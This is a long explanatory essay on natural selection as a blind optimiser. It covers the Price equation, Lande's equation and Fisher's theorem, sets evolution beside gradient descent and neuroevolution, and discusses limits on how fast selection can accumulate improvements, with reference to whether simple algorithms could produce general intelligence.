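# Evolution as an optimiser without foresight, and whether simple algorithms suffice given enough iterations

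## What is the evolutionary loop, and in what sense does it lack foresight?

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable variants differ in how many copies they leave. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858, and Darwin argued for it at length the next year in *On the Origin of Species*. It explains how eyes, wings and brains could arise without a designer, even though they look engineered. If the theory is right, human intelligence came from a very simple procedure repeated an enormous number of times. The procedures programmers use to train artificial neural networks are also simple and repetitive. Judging whether repetition is enough in either case requires understanding what the evolutionary procedure does at each step and what it cannot do.

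### The loop and its requirements

Evolution by natural selection has three requirements. Things must make copies of themselves. The copies must vary in ways that are heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. And the variants must differ in how many copies they leave. The process then runs as follows:

```
population = some things that copy themselves
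repeat:
    for each member of the population:
        it leaves copies, how many depending on how it fares here and now
        a few of those copies come out slightly changed
    population = whatever is alive now
```

A variant's fitness is the number of copies it is expected to leave. Biologists often divide this by the population's average to get relative fitness. Nothing in the loop calculates either number. A programmer who imitates evolution has to write a scoring function, but in nature organisms reproduce or fail to, and fitness is the biologist's summary of how much they tend to reproduce.

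The best-known statements of the requirements for evolution by natural selection come from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares two of them. In 1970 Lewontin required that fitness itself be heritable, but by 1978 he required only that traits be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows why the later version is better. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation and height is heritable, the population becomes taller, even if height makes no difference to breeding in the next generation and the tall parents' higher fitness is therefore not inherited.

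Even the improved recipe is best read as a good approximation, with exceptions and known corrections. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of cell that each split into two, where type A takes one day and type B takes two. Both leave exactly two offspring, so a simple count gives them equal fitness, but A multiplies by 2 each day and B by only about 1.41, so A takes over. A population can also meet every requirement and still not change. If each of two variants does better when it is rare, the population settles at a mixture and stays there. A trait may also fail to change if the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring resemble them least. The Price equation, an identity that splits evolutionary change into a selection part and a transmission part, accounts for such cases.

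### Four things people mean by "blind"

People who call evolution random, or who insist that it is not, may have any of four properties in mind.

Mutation is random with respect to need, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help. Some copying errors are still much more common than others. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this randomness in 1943 by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposing each one to a virus. If the exposure had induced resistance, the cultures should all have had roughly similar numbers of survivors. Instead, a few had a great many and most had few or none, which is what one expects if resistance arises at random moments before exposure and an early mutant has time to leave many descendants. The loop would also run without this randomness. Godfrey-Smith deliberately leaves it out of the conditions because selection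 can also act on variation biased in a useful direction, although selection then explains less of the result.

Selection is not random. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) contrasts it with chance by comparing two knockout tournaments. If 1,024 people enter a coin-tossing tournament, one of them is certain to win ten tosses in a row, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to win an eleventh. The winner of a tennis tournament would probably beat the early losers again, although the best player sometimes loses in the first round. Real populations undergo both selection, which resembles the tennis tournament, and genetic drift, which resembles the coin-tossing. Drift is random change in the frequency of variants, and it is strongest in small populations.

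The evolutionary loop has no goal. It contains no standard of a good organism, only differences in numbers of copies, and some genes spread even though they do nothing to help the animals that carry them reproduce. Darwin's prose obscured this. *Natural selection according to Darwin* points out that the first edition of the *Origin* habitually described selection as if it were an intelligent agent, "intently watching each slight alteration" in an organism. Life as a whole also has no single direction. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky (2007) prefers the plural "evolutions" because the evolution of foxes works against the evolution of rabbits.

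Finally, selection cannot accept a loss now for the sake of a gain later, because it does not choose changes by predicting their later effects. This is what "no foresight" means here.

Suppose an organism has fitness 1, mutation A or B alone lowers it to 0.99, and the two together raise it to 1.05. An engineer who knew these numbers would add A, accept the temporary loss, and then add B. Under selection, carriers of A leave 1% fewer offspring than their neighbours, so their share of the population shrinks, on average, to about 37% of its starting size after a hundred generations. The 5% gain doesn't affect this decline, because no organism with both mutations exists yet to leave offspring.

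Biologists picture the situation as a fitness landscape, in which each possible genotype is a point, its fitness is the height at that point, and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. The original organism is at a local optimum, which means it is fitter than all its neighbours, although fitter genotypes exist further away. A valley of lower fitness separates it from the higher peak.

Populations do sometimes cross a valley, and one way is by drift. For a simple population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, a new mutation that changes fitness by a fraction s will eventually spread to everyone with a probability of about (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)). With s = −0.01 and a population of 100, the harmful mutation A spreads to everyone about once in every 316 times it arises, compared with once in 100 for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 1,000, the chance is about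 one in 24 billion. Once everyone carries A, B is an improvement, and selection can spread it. Large populations have another way across. A keeps arising faster than selection can remove it, so there are always a few carriers, and B may arise in one of them before its line dies out. Both routes depend on luck and become much harder as the valley gets deeper or wider. Evolution can therefore pass through a worse state, but it doesn't do so because a better one lies beyond it.

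Most complex organs probably did not need many such crossings. Yudkowsky describes an easier pattern, in which A is useful by itself and B is useful only where A is present. Suppose B gives a 5% advantage to organisms that have A. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, so B has little chance of spreading until A is common. The parts can end up thoroughly dependent on one another, but they have to appear in an order that makes each one useful when it appears. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a human programmer, who can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, many of them useless until the rest are finished.

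### The weasel program

In the 1980s the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small program to answer the common objection to evolution that complicated things are too improbable to arise by chance. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters counting the spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible strings, about 1.2 × 10^40. A machine guessing a trillion whole strings a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 27 billion of finding the line.

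Dawkins's program begins with a random string, makes many copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the target, and repeats the process with that copy. In three runs it reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. The blog post *Richard Dawkins writes about his weasel alogrithm* (2009) calculates that, with 100 copies per generation and a 4% chance of error at each letter, the program takes 79 generations on average. It would therefore examine about 7,900 strings, compared with roughly 10^40 for blind guessing.

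The saving comes from keeping partial success. Someone who guesses whole strings and gets 20 letters right loses them with the next guess, while the program builds on them. Dawkins called these single-step and cumulative selection. Cumulative selection depends on copying that is accurate, but not too accurate. In the blog post's table, an error rate of 1% lengthens the wait from 79 generations to 145, because new letters appear too rarely. High error rates destroy letters that were already right. When 27 letters are right and one is wrong, about a third of copies keep all 27 at a 4% error rate, but only about a tenth do at 8%. With just 25 copies per generation, the expected wait rises from 263 generations at 4% to 1,394 at 8%.

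The program answers the complaint about chance, but it misleads as a model of evolution, as Dawkins said himself. It scores each string by its closeness to a distant target that the programmer has written in beforehand, and nature has no such target. A half-formed wing spreads only if it helps its bearer now, perhaps for gliding or keeping warm, however much it resembles a finished wing. Dawkins later wrote a program without a target, in which nine numerical "genes" control the drawing of a branching figure, but a person still selects which figure to breed from.

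The weasel program's scoring also makes the search easy. Every string has 728 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, and unless the string is already perfect, at least one of them is better, so single-letter improvements can lead all the way to the target. If a string instead earned one point for a complete match and nothing otherwise, the program would do about as badly as guessing, even with the same copying, errors and selection, because a string with 27 correct letters would score the same as gibberish. Cumulative selection is fast when small improvements lead most of the way to the target, and whether they do depends on the problem. Complexity theorists have worked out how the number of steps grows for many kinds of problem, and the answers differ enormously.

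Unlike natural selection, the weasel program has a goal, but it also lacks foresight. It would never select a worse string now to reach a better one sooner.

### Selection as an algorithm

Dennett describes Darwin's discovery as an algorithm, or more precisely a large family of algorithms. He says algorithms have three features. They don't depend on a particular material, so long division works the same in pencil or in neon. Each step is simple enough for a machine, or a person who just follows instructions, to carry out. And if the steps are carried out correctly, the result is guaranteed. This holds even when some steps involve chance. In long division, one can guess the next digit at random, check it, and move it up or down, and still get the right answer.

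On Dennett's reading, Darwin's argument has a logical part and an empirical part. The logical part is that if organisms vary, inherit traits and compete, the better-equipped will tend to be preserved. The empirical part, which takes up most of the *Origin*, is that these conditions do hold, over and over again. Dennett compares the logical part on its own to the investor's rule "buy low, sell high", which is infallible but useless because nobody can tell in time whether its conditions are met.

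Philosophers have objected that the three features are very loose, since almost any process that can be described in steps has them, including opening a can. This seems right, so the word "algorithm" explains little without the details of the particular loop. The guarantee is also limited. A tournament guarantees that someone will win, but not that the winner will be any good. Similarly, variation, heredity and differences in fitness make it likely that better copiers will become more common, but they do not guarantee eyes, brains or anything else in particular.

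The account does establish that a process can produce things far more capable than itself. In *Evolution as Algorithm* (1995), a short companion paper, Dennett quotes an anonymous reviewer of 1867 who complained that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer". Dennett replies that the reviewer had understood the theory perfectly. The paper also introduces what Dennett calls cranes, which are products of natural selection that speed up later design without help from a mind that was there at the start.

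An outer loop is a slow process that changes a learner between lifetimes or training runs and is judged only by results. An inner loop is the faster learning or planning that happens within one lifetime or training run. In human evolution, the outer loop is natural selection, and the inner loop is what a person's brain does between birth and death. Here, only the inner loop has foresight. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts Dennett's example of a termite mound that looks uncannily like Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona. No termite has a plan of the mound. Gaudí did plan the church in advance, but with a brain that evolution had produced without a plan.

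### What "unguided" implies

In *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) argues that many people accept that humans came from unguided evolution but not what follows from it. They talk as if real understanding or creativity could not consist of physical parts interacting. Masley uses "unguided" to mean that nothing outside the simple process added information or nudged it, so every part of human thought was built from physical parts in small steps.

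Masley also argues against a hidden, non-physical ingredient in the mind. For natural selection to have made use of one, the ingredient would have to affect the world enough to change how well organisms reproduce, yet so little that no physics experiment has ever detected it. Masley finds this combination bizarre. The argument may not persuade readers who reject his naturalism, the view that the physical world is all there is, but for those who accept naturalism, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a blind loop was enough to produce a human mind.

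That is a conclusion about what is possible, and it leaves the cost entirely open. A process that produced intelligence on one planet in a trillion would be exactly as unguided as one that did so on every planet with liquid water. The question whether simple algorithms suffice, given enough iterations, therefore needs splitting into three claims:

1. The in-principle claim: a simple loop can reach general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve problems across most domains that humans can handle, including new ones.
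2. The feasibility claim: a simple loop can do so in a feasible number of steps.
3. The machine claim: simple learning algorithms running in computers will do so.

Anyone who agrees with Masley about human origins has accepted the in-principle claim. That does not imply the feasibility claim, since guessing whole strings would also produce the weasel line in principle, but would take far too long. The machine claim is partly independent of both. A computer can run algorithms that extract more information from each trial than a count of surviving offspring provides, so the machine claim could be true even if blind selection is too slow. It could also be false, even if intelligence evolved easily, if those algorithms lack something that bodies, environments and billions of years supplied.

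## Is natural selection an optimiser, and how does its step compare with gradient descent?

An optimiser is a procedure that changes something step by step to raise or lower a chosen quantity. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is a clear example. A programmer picks a measure of error, called the loss, and the computer works out from the model's equations how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Natural selection has no measure of error and no equations to work from, but the arithmetic of a single generation has nearly the same form as a gradient step. Biologists have argued for most of a century about whether that makes evolution an optimiser.

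### The Price equation

The arithmetic starts from an identity that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Suppose a population contains several types. Each type has a share q of the population, a trait value z (height, say) and a relative fitness w, where w averages 1 across the population. One generation later, the type's descendants make up a share qw. Their average trait may differ from their parents' by some amount Δz, because of mutation or imperfect inheritance. The new population mean is the sum of qw(z + Δz) over all types, and the old mean was the sum of qz. Subtracting the old from the new gives

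change in mean = sum of q(w − 1)z + sum of qwΔz

The first sum is the covariance of w and z, a measure of how strongly the two rise together. The second is the average of Δz, with each type weighted by its fitness. In the usual notation,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of transmission.

Suppose three equally common types have traits 1, 2 and 3, and their members leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring each. Average fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If offspring match their parents exactly, the types' shares change from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the mean trait rises from 2 to 2.33. Relative fitness plotted against the trait is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, and the variance of the trait is 2/3. Slope times variance is 1/3, which equals the change in the mean. This always works, because the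 slope of a least-squares line is the covariance divided by the variance.

Transmission can cancel the entire gain from selection. If the offspring of the trait-3 parents average only 2.33, while the other types breed true, the second term is 1/2 × (−2/3) = −1/3, and the mean stays at 2.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives essentially this derivation and stresses how little it assumes. Because fitness here is defined as a type's new share divided by its old one, the equation holds for any population but cannot be used to predict anything until the fitnesses are obtained from another source.

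### Lande's equation and the gradient

Slope times variance is already close to a gradient step. The geneticist Russell Lande made the connection explicit in the 1970s. For one trait, as *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* sets it out, the change in the mean over a generation is the additive genetic variance multiplied by the selection gradient. The additive genetic variance is the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes added together, which is the part offspring inherit predictably. The selection gradient is the derivative of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to the mean trait. For several traits at once the equation becomes

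Δz̄ = Gβ

where β lists the selection gradients and G is a matrix with the traits' additive genetic variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere.

Gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed, uses the rule "new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient". In Lande's equation, G takes the place of the step size. A programmer picks the step size, which in the simplest version is the same in every direction, whereas G is a property of the population and usually differs between directions.

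A trait with no heritable variation does not change, however steep the fitness gradient. If two traits share genes, selection on one also changes the other. Suppose selection favours higher values of two traits, with gradients of 0.2 and 0.1, and each has a genetic variance of 1, but their covariance is −0.8. The first trait changes by 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12. The second changes by 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06, so it falls even though selection favours an increase. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* points to real cases in which heritable traits under selection stay the same or change in the direction opposite to selection because they are correlated with unmeasured traits. The step as a whole still goes uphill, though not by the steepest route. Multiplying each trait's gradient by its change and adding the results gives 0.024 − 0.006 = 0.018, and a covariance matrix can never make that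 total negative.

Selection also shrinks its own steps by reducing variance. In the three-type example, the variance drops from 0.67 to 0.56 after one generation, and the next step is 0.24 instead of 0.33. Without new mutations, the whole population would end up with trait 3 and stop changing, even if a trait of 4 would be better.

Gradient descent calculates the slope at a single point, whereas in a population the slope is a statistical summary of which individuals happened to breed. Grimmer (2026) points out in *Direct From Darwin* that, as a result, a population with a bell-shaped spread of traits climbs a landscape averaged over that spread, so bumps much narrower than the spread have little effect on it.

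### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Forty years before Price, Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, found the special case in which the trait is relative fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so selection raises average relative fitness by its variance. Relative fitness has a variance of 1/6 among the three types above, and their average fitness rises by a sixth, from 2 to 2.33.

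The general version is the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, splits the change in mean fitness into parts with different causes. According to the theorem, the rate of change due to selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so neither can this part of the change. Fisher compared the result to the second law of thermodynamics.

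Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection, so it doesn't imply that populations become steadily fitter. Fisher put the rest of the change under "deterioration of the environment", and an organism's environment includes the other members of its species. Many biologists nevertheless concluded that populations do become steadily fitter, and *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* notes that W. D. Hamilton appealed to this idea when he introduced the theory of kin selection.

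*The purpose of adaptation* illustrates the difference with a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours but make life worse for everyone. As an invented numerical example, let p be the selfish fraction, and let cooperators have a fitness of 3 − 2p and selfish individuals 3.5 − 2p. When 10% are selfish, the fitnesses are 2.8 and 3.3, with an average of 2.85. In the next generation, 11.6% are selfish. If the two fitnesses had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the average by 0.008, as Fisher's theorem requires. But the additional selfishness lowers everyone's fitness by 0.032, so the average falls by 0.024. The theorem holds in every generation, yet the process continues until everyone is selfish and has a fitness of 1.5, half that of a population of cooperators.

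Fisher knew that the total could fall. Ten pages after the theorem, as Grafen's 2020 paper recounts, he gave a fuller equation:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

Here M is mean fitness, measured as a growth rate, W is the theorem's additive genetic variance, D is the deterioration of the environment, and M/C represents the effect of crowding, where C is a constant. Fisher expected D to come largely from other species. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes a passage in which he judged evolutionary changes in "associated organisms" to be probably more important than changes in climate.

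Price found the theorem disappointing because it leaves D out, and the population geneticists Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards have also doubted that the partial change means much biologically. Grafen replies that formalising Darwin's claim that selection improves organisms requires isolating selection's contribution, and that the critics offer no other way to do it. His reply is a fair defence of the theorem as an account of selection, but it doesn't support the forecast that fitness will rise.

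### One form for many algorithms

Frank takes the resemblance to gradient descent much further. His "force-metric-bias law" writes one update of almost any learning procedure as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where θ is the list of parameters or average traits. The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M stretches or shrinks the step in each direction. The bias b covers systematic changes that the current slope does not produce, and ξ is noise. Frank obtains Mf from the covariance term of the Price equation and b from its transmission term, then fits standard algorithms into the same slots. Two of them need introducing. Newton's method uses the curvature of the landscape to take long steps where the slope changes slowly and short ones where it changes fast. Adam is the optimiser that many programmers use for neural networks, and it keeps running averages of past gradients.

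| Procedure | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness on traits | Covariance of heritable traits | Imperfect transmission | Genetic drift |
| Gradient descent | Gradient at one point | A fixed step size | None | None |
| Newton's method | Gradient at one point | Inverse of the curvature | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient from a random sample of the data | A fixed step size | None | Sampling error |
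| Adam | Gradient from a random sample of the data | A separate step size for each parameter, smaller where recent gradients were large | Momentum from past gradients | Sampling error |

On this view, the procedures differ mainly in where they get their information. Newton's method uses one point and the shape of the landscape around it. A population samples many points at once. Adam has only one point at a time, but its record of earlier points partly substitutes for a population.

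Steps with the same form can use better or worse metrics. Newton's method calculates its metric from the landscape, while a population's covariances come from its history of mutation, selection and mating. Those covariances may suit the slope ahead, or they may completely prevent movement in the best direction, as in the example of the two correlated traits.

Grimmer complains that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative". One can match an algorithm's parts to the terms of Frank's law without learning whether any evolving population could behave that way. The noise term is the weakest part, because Frank adds it to complete the equation instead of deriving it from genetic drift. The criticism seems right, and Frank partly concedes it by calling the law a notational partition of change, valuable for the connections it reveals.

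### Deriving optimisers from a population

Grimmer works in the opposite direction, from a model population to the algorithms it yields. The population is asexual and so large that chance has no effect on it as a whole. Each genotype is a list of continuous numbers, like the weights of a neural network. Every generation, the model multiplies each genotype's share by its fitness, then blurs the distribution slightly to represent mutation, which scatters offspring evenly around their parents.

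The descendants of one individual start out identical, so selection has nothing to act on and their average trait stays the same, but mutation gives them a variance of μ². In the next generation, the average moves by μ² times the slope of log fitness, and in the generation after that by 2μ² times the slope at the new position. The average is therefore following gradient ascent on log fitness, with the family's variance as the step size.

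After enough generations the family is too spread out for this approximation to work. Grimmer then follows a randomly chosen, narrower subgroup of it. The subgroup's average generally differs a little from the family's, and this random offset is the model's genetic drift. Its variance cannot be chosen freely:

variance of the drift = μ² − (new variance − old variance)

Shrinking the step therefore adds noise. Since the drift's variance cannot be negative, the step size cannot grow by more than μ² per generation.

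Different choices of subgroup give several familiar optimisers. Round clusters give stochastic gradient descent with added noise. Elongated clusters give methods that take longer steps in some directions than in others. If the cluster is wide enough for the curvature of the landscape to matter, the rule becomes a form of Newton's method, damped by the inverse of the cluster's variance to prevent excessively large steps.

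Adam does not fit without a change. Its momentum keeps the parameters moving for a while even where the current gradient is zero, whereas a population there can only drift. Grimmer fixes this by letting past gradients stretch the cluster in the direction of earlier progress, so that they amplify any current selection but have no effect without it. A smaller change stops the cluster's shape from depending on a gradient that has not yet acted on it.

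Grimmer tried the modified Adam on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test that here looks like a narrow, curving ridge leading up to a peak. Ordinary noisy gradient ascent needed a variance of about 0.000003 to stay on the ridge, far below the mutation variance of 0.0001, and it mostly wandered at random. Adam and the modified Adam both passed the test.

Grimmer describes the subgroups as a bookkeeping device, so a modeller who tracks clusters shaped to suit a Newton-like method has not shown that the species has that shape. The derivation also assumes that a genotype's fitness does not depend on how common other genotypes are. It therefore shows that selection on a given landscape can produce these steps, but not whether real populations have a landscape of the required kind.

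### Trial and error that follows a slope

In an earlier paper, *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied mutation in a single neural network rather than a population. Each trial adds a small random number with variance σ² to every weight. The network keeps the change if the loss U does not rise, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU. A larger β makes the network less likely to keep a change that raises the loss.

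About half of all tiny mutations lower the loss, and half raise it. The first half always survive, while the second half survive slightly less often, and the difference is larger where the slope is steeper. Averaged over many runs, what remains is a movement straight down the slope:

average change per trial = −(βσ²/2) × gradient of U

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise in individual runs. If the algorithm rejects every harmful mutation, the average movement still follows the gradient, but its length is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is. The match becomes exact only as the mutations shrink toward zero, but Whitelam and colleagues also observed it in simulations with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

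On average, blind trial and error can follow the same direction as gradient descent, but it is far less efficient. In a network with a million weights, a typical mutation has a length of about 1,000σ, of which about 0.4σ is progress down the slope and nearly all the rest is sideways motion.

Grimmer accepts the mathematics but objects to calling this evolution. The acceptance rule comes from the physics of heated particles, with β as an inverse temperature, whereas genetic drift is a sampling effect unrelated to heat. For the steps to shrink over time, as they usually do in machine learning, either the "temperature" or the mutation rate has to fall on a schedule, and there is no biological reason for such a schedule.

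The objection has some force, but population genetics has a counterpart to temperature. By the formula given earlier for a mutation's chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, a mutation with advantage s is e^(2(N−1)s) times as likely to spread as one with an equal disadvantage. With N = 100 and s = 0.01, the ratio is about 7. The network's acceptance rule has the same exponential form, with β in place of 2(N−1). Small populations are "hot", so many harmful mutations spread through them, and large ones are "cold". The physics is therefore a reasonable model of drift, but only if mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time.

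### Does evolution optimise anything?

All the results so far assume a fixed fitness landscape. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) argues instead that "evolution is not, generically, optimization". Fitness almost always depends on what other organisms are doing, so a population changes the landscape as it adapts to it. Some biologists call this changing landscape a seascape, and it provides no fixed objective to optimise.

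Natural selection can leave a whole population worse off, as when plants compete for light. A trunk benefits a plant while its neighbours are bushes, because it lifts the plant's leaves out of the shade and shades the bushes. Once every plant has a trunk, they are all shaded again and have less energy for seeds. Bacterial toxins are a harder case for the view that selection is an optimiser. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can displace ordinary ones. When only immune bacteria are left, those that stop making the toxin save energy and take over. Bacteria that also stop making the antidote then replace them, and making the toxin becomes an advantage again. No fixed quantity can rise at every step of this cycle, because it would have to return to its starting value.

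The exceptions are what game theorists call potential games, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by switching strategy. For these games, the analogy with optimisation is exact, according to *Disc Game Dynamics*. The same difficulty arises outside biology, since two neural networks that train against each other by gradient descent can also cycle instead of converging.

Mean fitness can fall even when an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* discusses a 1964 model by the statistician P. A. P. Moran in which two genes interact, mean fitness declines and the population settles far from any peak. The decline is caused by recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in one offspring. Suppose organisms carry one copy of each of two genes, and AB has a fitness of 1.05, ab has 1, and the mismatched combinations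 Ab and aB have 0.9. A population that is half AB and half ab has an average fitness of 1.025. If it mates at random and the genes are on separate chromosomes, a quarter of the next generation is mismatched, and the average falls to about 0.99.

Drift and changing environments are weaker objections to calling natural selection an optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent is noisy too, and it is still an optimiser. So is a process with a moving target, even though it may never reach that target. In Grafen's 2020 model, the best trait value moves at a steady rate, and the population ends up following it at a constant distance. The lag is longer if the target moves faster or selection is weaker, and shorter if mutation supplies more variation. Frequency dependence is a stronger objection because each step can itself move the target in a way that leaves everyone worse off.

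Much of the disagreement is about what "maximise" means. Birch separates claims about a population's average fitness from claims about individual organisms, and claims about evolution's equilibria from claims about its direction. Selection can lower average fitness even if each organism does the best it can given what the others do. In the selfish population above, everyone ends up badly off, but no individual could do better by being the only one to cooperate.

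Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, defends a version of this claim about individuals. He argues that the Price equation is not enough by itself, because it records who reproduced but not whose actions were responsible. He therefore adds a decision problem, in which an organism has a set of possible forms or behaviours and a payoff to maximise, and proves links between the two. Roughly, every organism is solving its problem as well as possible if and only if selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency and no available variant would spread. In this sense, natural selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising fitness, without calculating anything.

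The proof assumes that all organisms face the same challenges, apart from luck, and that they pass on their genes without mutation or bias. The 2002 version leaves out frequency dependence and social behaviour, which provide the critics' best examples, although Grafen presents that version as a first step toward including them. Birch concludes that neither these links nor Fisher's theorem establishes a maximisation principle with real biological meaning.

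The sickle-cell gene illustrates his worry. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Selection keeps the gene at an intermediate frequency, so some children of healthy parents are born with two copies. The mixture is stable even though not everyone has the best available phenotype. A defender of the principle can answer that this stability is temporary. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that halts wherever the genetic details hold it up, until a new mutation restarts it. It reaches its final stop only when each organism's behaviour is the best reply to the others'. On this view, the principle holds in the very long run, provided the right mutations occur.

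Birch suggests looking for maximisation trait by trait and showing that the conditions held in each case, which seems the most sensible position. Hill-climbing is a fair description of much of the evolution of eyes, because the optics of a lens do not change when good lenses become common. It is a poor description of how tree height evolved, because the advantage of being tall depends on the height of the surrounding trees.

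### One step and a long run

The formal identity concerns the direction of a single step. Given heritable variation and a set of fitnesses, selection moves the average in a direction that would raise fitness if nothing else changed. Grafen's 2002 paper explains why there is no general guarantee of improvement over even two steps. A gene's effect on fitness depends on which other genes are present, and that mix changes each generation. Selection may therefore improve one quantity between the first and second generations and a different one between the second and third, and neither has to be higher at the end than at the start.

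That problem disappears if each genotype has a fixed fitness and offspring inherit a parent's whole genotype, as they do in asexual species apart from new mutations. Even then, a population may not reach the highest peak, because, as Frank notes, gradient methods tend to get stuck at local optima. Two populations that follow the same rule from opposite sides of a valley can finish on peaks of very different heights. Gradient descent can in principle get stuck in the same way, yet in practice it trains very large networks well, so how good the result is depends on the landscape as well as the step rule.

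The size of each step is proportional to the heritable variation, which selection uses up. Over many generations, the pace depends on how quickly mutation and recombination can replace that variation, so the identity doesn't determine how long the climb takes.

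## How fast can blind selection accumulate improvements?

Most beneficial mutations disappear because each starts in a single organism, which may die young or fail to breed for reasons unrelated to the mutation. If a mutation has an advantage of s = 0.03, its carriers leave 1.03 offspring on average for every one that non-carriers leave. When family size varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution, the first carrier has a 36% chance of leaving no offspring, compared with 37% for an organism without the mutation.

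Chance largely determines whether a mutation survives while it has few copies, because luck averages out only over many. In the formula given earlier for a mutation's chance of spreading, the only term containing N is practically zero for a beneficial mutation in a large population, which leaves about 2s. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million.

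After that the spread is steady but slow. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 3% a generation (s = 0.03). In a population of size N, it takes roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations to climb from about 1/N to about N. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives a figure of 768 generations for a population of 100,000. For a population of 500,000 it takes only 875, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size.

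Population size affects the wait for a successful mutation much more than the time the mutation takes to spread. With a million organisms and one copying error per hundred million bases, any particular base mutates in some organism about once every hundred generations. Even with a 3% advantage, 94% of these mutations die out, so the average wait for a successful one is about 1,700 generations, longer than the 920 or so it then needs to spread. With 100,000 organisms, the wait is ten times as long.

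Many improvements can spread at the same time, and biologists have argued for decades about how many. If improvements had to spread one after another, evolution would accumulate about one every thousand generations.

### The cost of selection

In 1957 J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, tried to set a limit by counting deaths. A new gene can replace an old one only if the organisms with the old one die, or fail to breed, more often than they would have with the new one. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, call the extra failures selective deaths and retrace Haldane's argument. When a fraction p of the population carries the mutation, there are s(1 − p)N selective deaths per generation. Over the whole spread they add up to about

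N × ln(1/p₀)

where p₀ is the starting frequency. The advantage s has dropped out, because a weaker advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes proportionally longer. Starting from one in 10,000, the total is 9.2 times the population, or 18.4 times in a typical case where organisms carry two copies of each gene. Haldane allowed for 20 to 30 times.

He then guessed, on little evidence, that selective deaths could amount to about 10% of a population per generation. At that rate, deaths totalling 30 times the population size would take 300 generations. When protein data later showed mammals changing much faster than that, Motoo Kimura concluded that most of the changes make no difference to fitness and spread by drift, which requires no selective deaths. This became the neutral theory of molecular evolution.

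Haldane's estimate of the deaths needed to spread a mutation has held up better than his estimate that each spread takes 300 generations. He converted deaths into generations by comparing the average organism with an ideal one that carries every mutation currently spreading, but when many are spreading, no such organism exists. Warren Ewens instead used the fittest organism likely to be alive, which in a population of a million is about five standard deviations above average. With Haldane's 10% allowance, a mutation with a 1% advantage can then complete its spread about every 20 generations. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein dropped the comparison. If each adult leaves k offspring on which selection can act, and a mutation starts at frequency p₀, the minimum interval between completed spreads is ln(1/p₀)/ln(k). That is 97 generations for k = 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, but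 only 13 for k = 2.

The 10% figure therefore matters a great deal. Matheson and colleagues checked it against experimental data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight environments. In all eight, far more than 10% of deaths were selective. The growing conditions were artificial, so the result is weak evidence about any wild population, but it does show that 10% is not a universal limit.

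### A limit in bits

One can also measure the budget in bits of information, each of which eliminates half the possibilities. If a pair has 16 offspring and selection determines which two survive, it cuts the candidates to an eighth, which is three bits.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates a bound he first derived in 1995. If each pair in a species has b offspring, the species can gain at most about log₂(b/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is one bit for four offspring. Worden counts information in traits, not in DNA. A species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed, or when the spread of its body weights halves.

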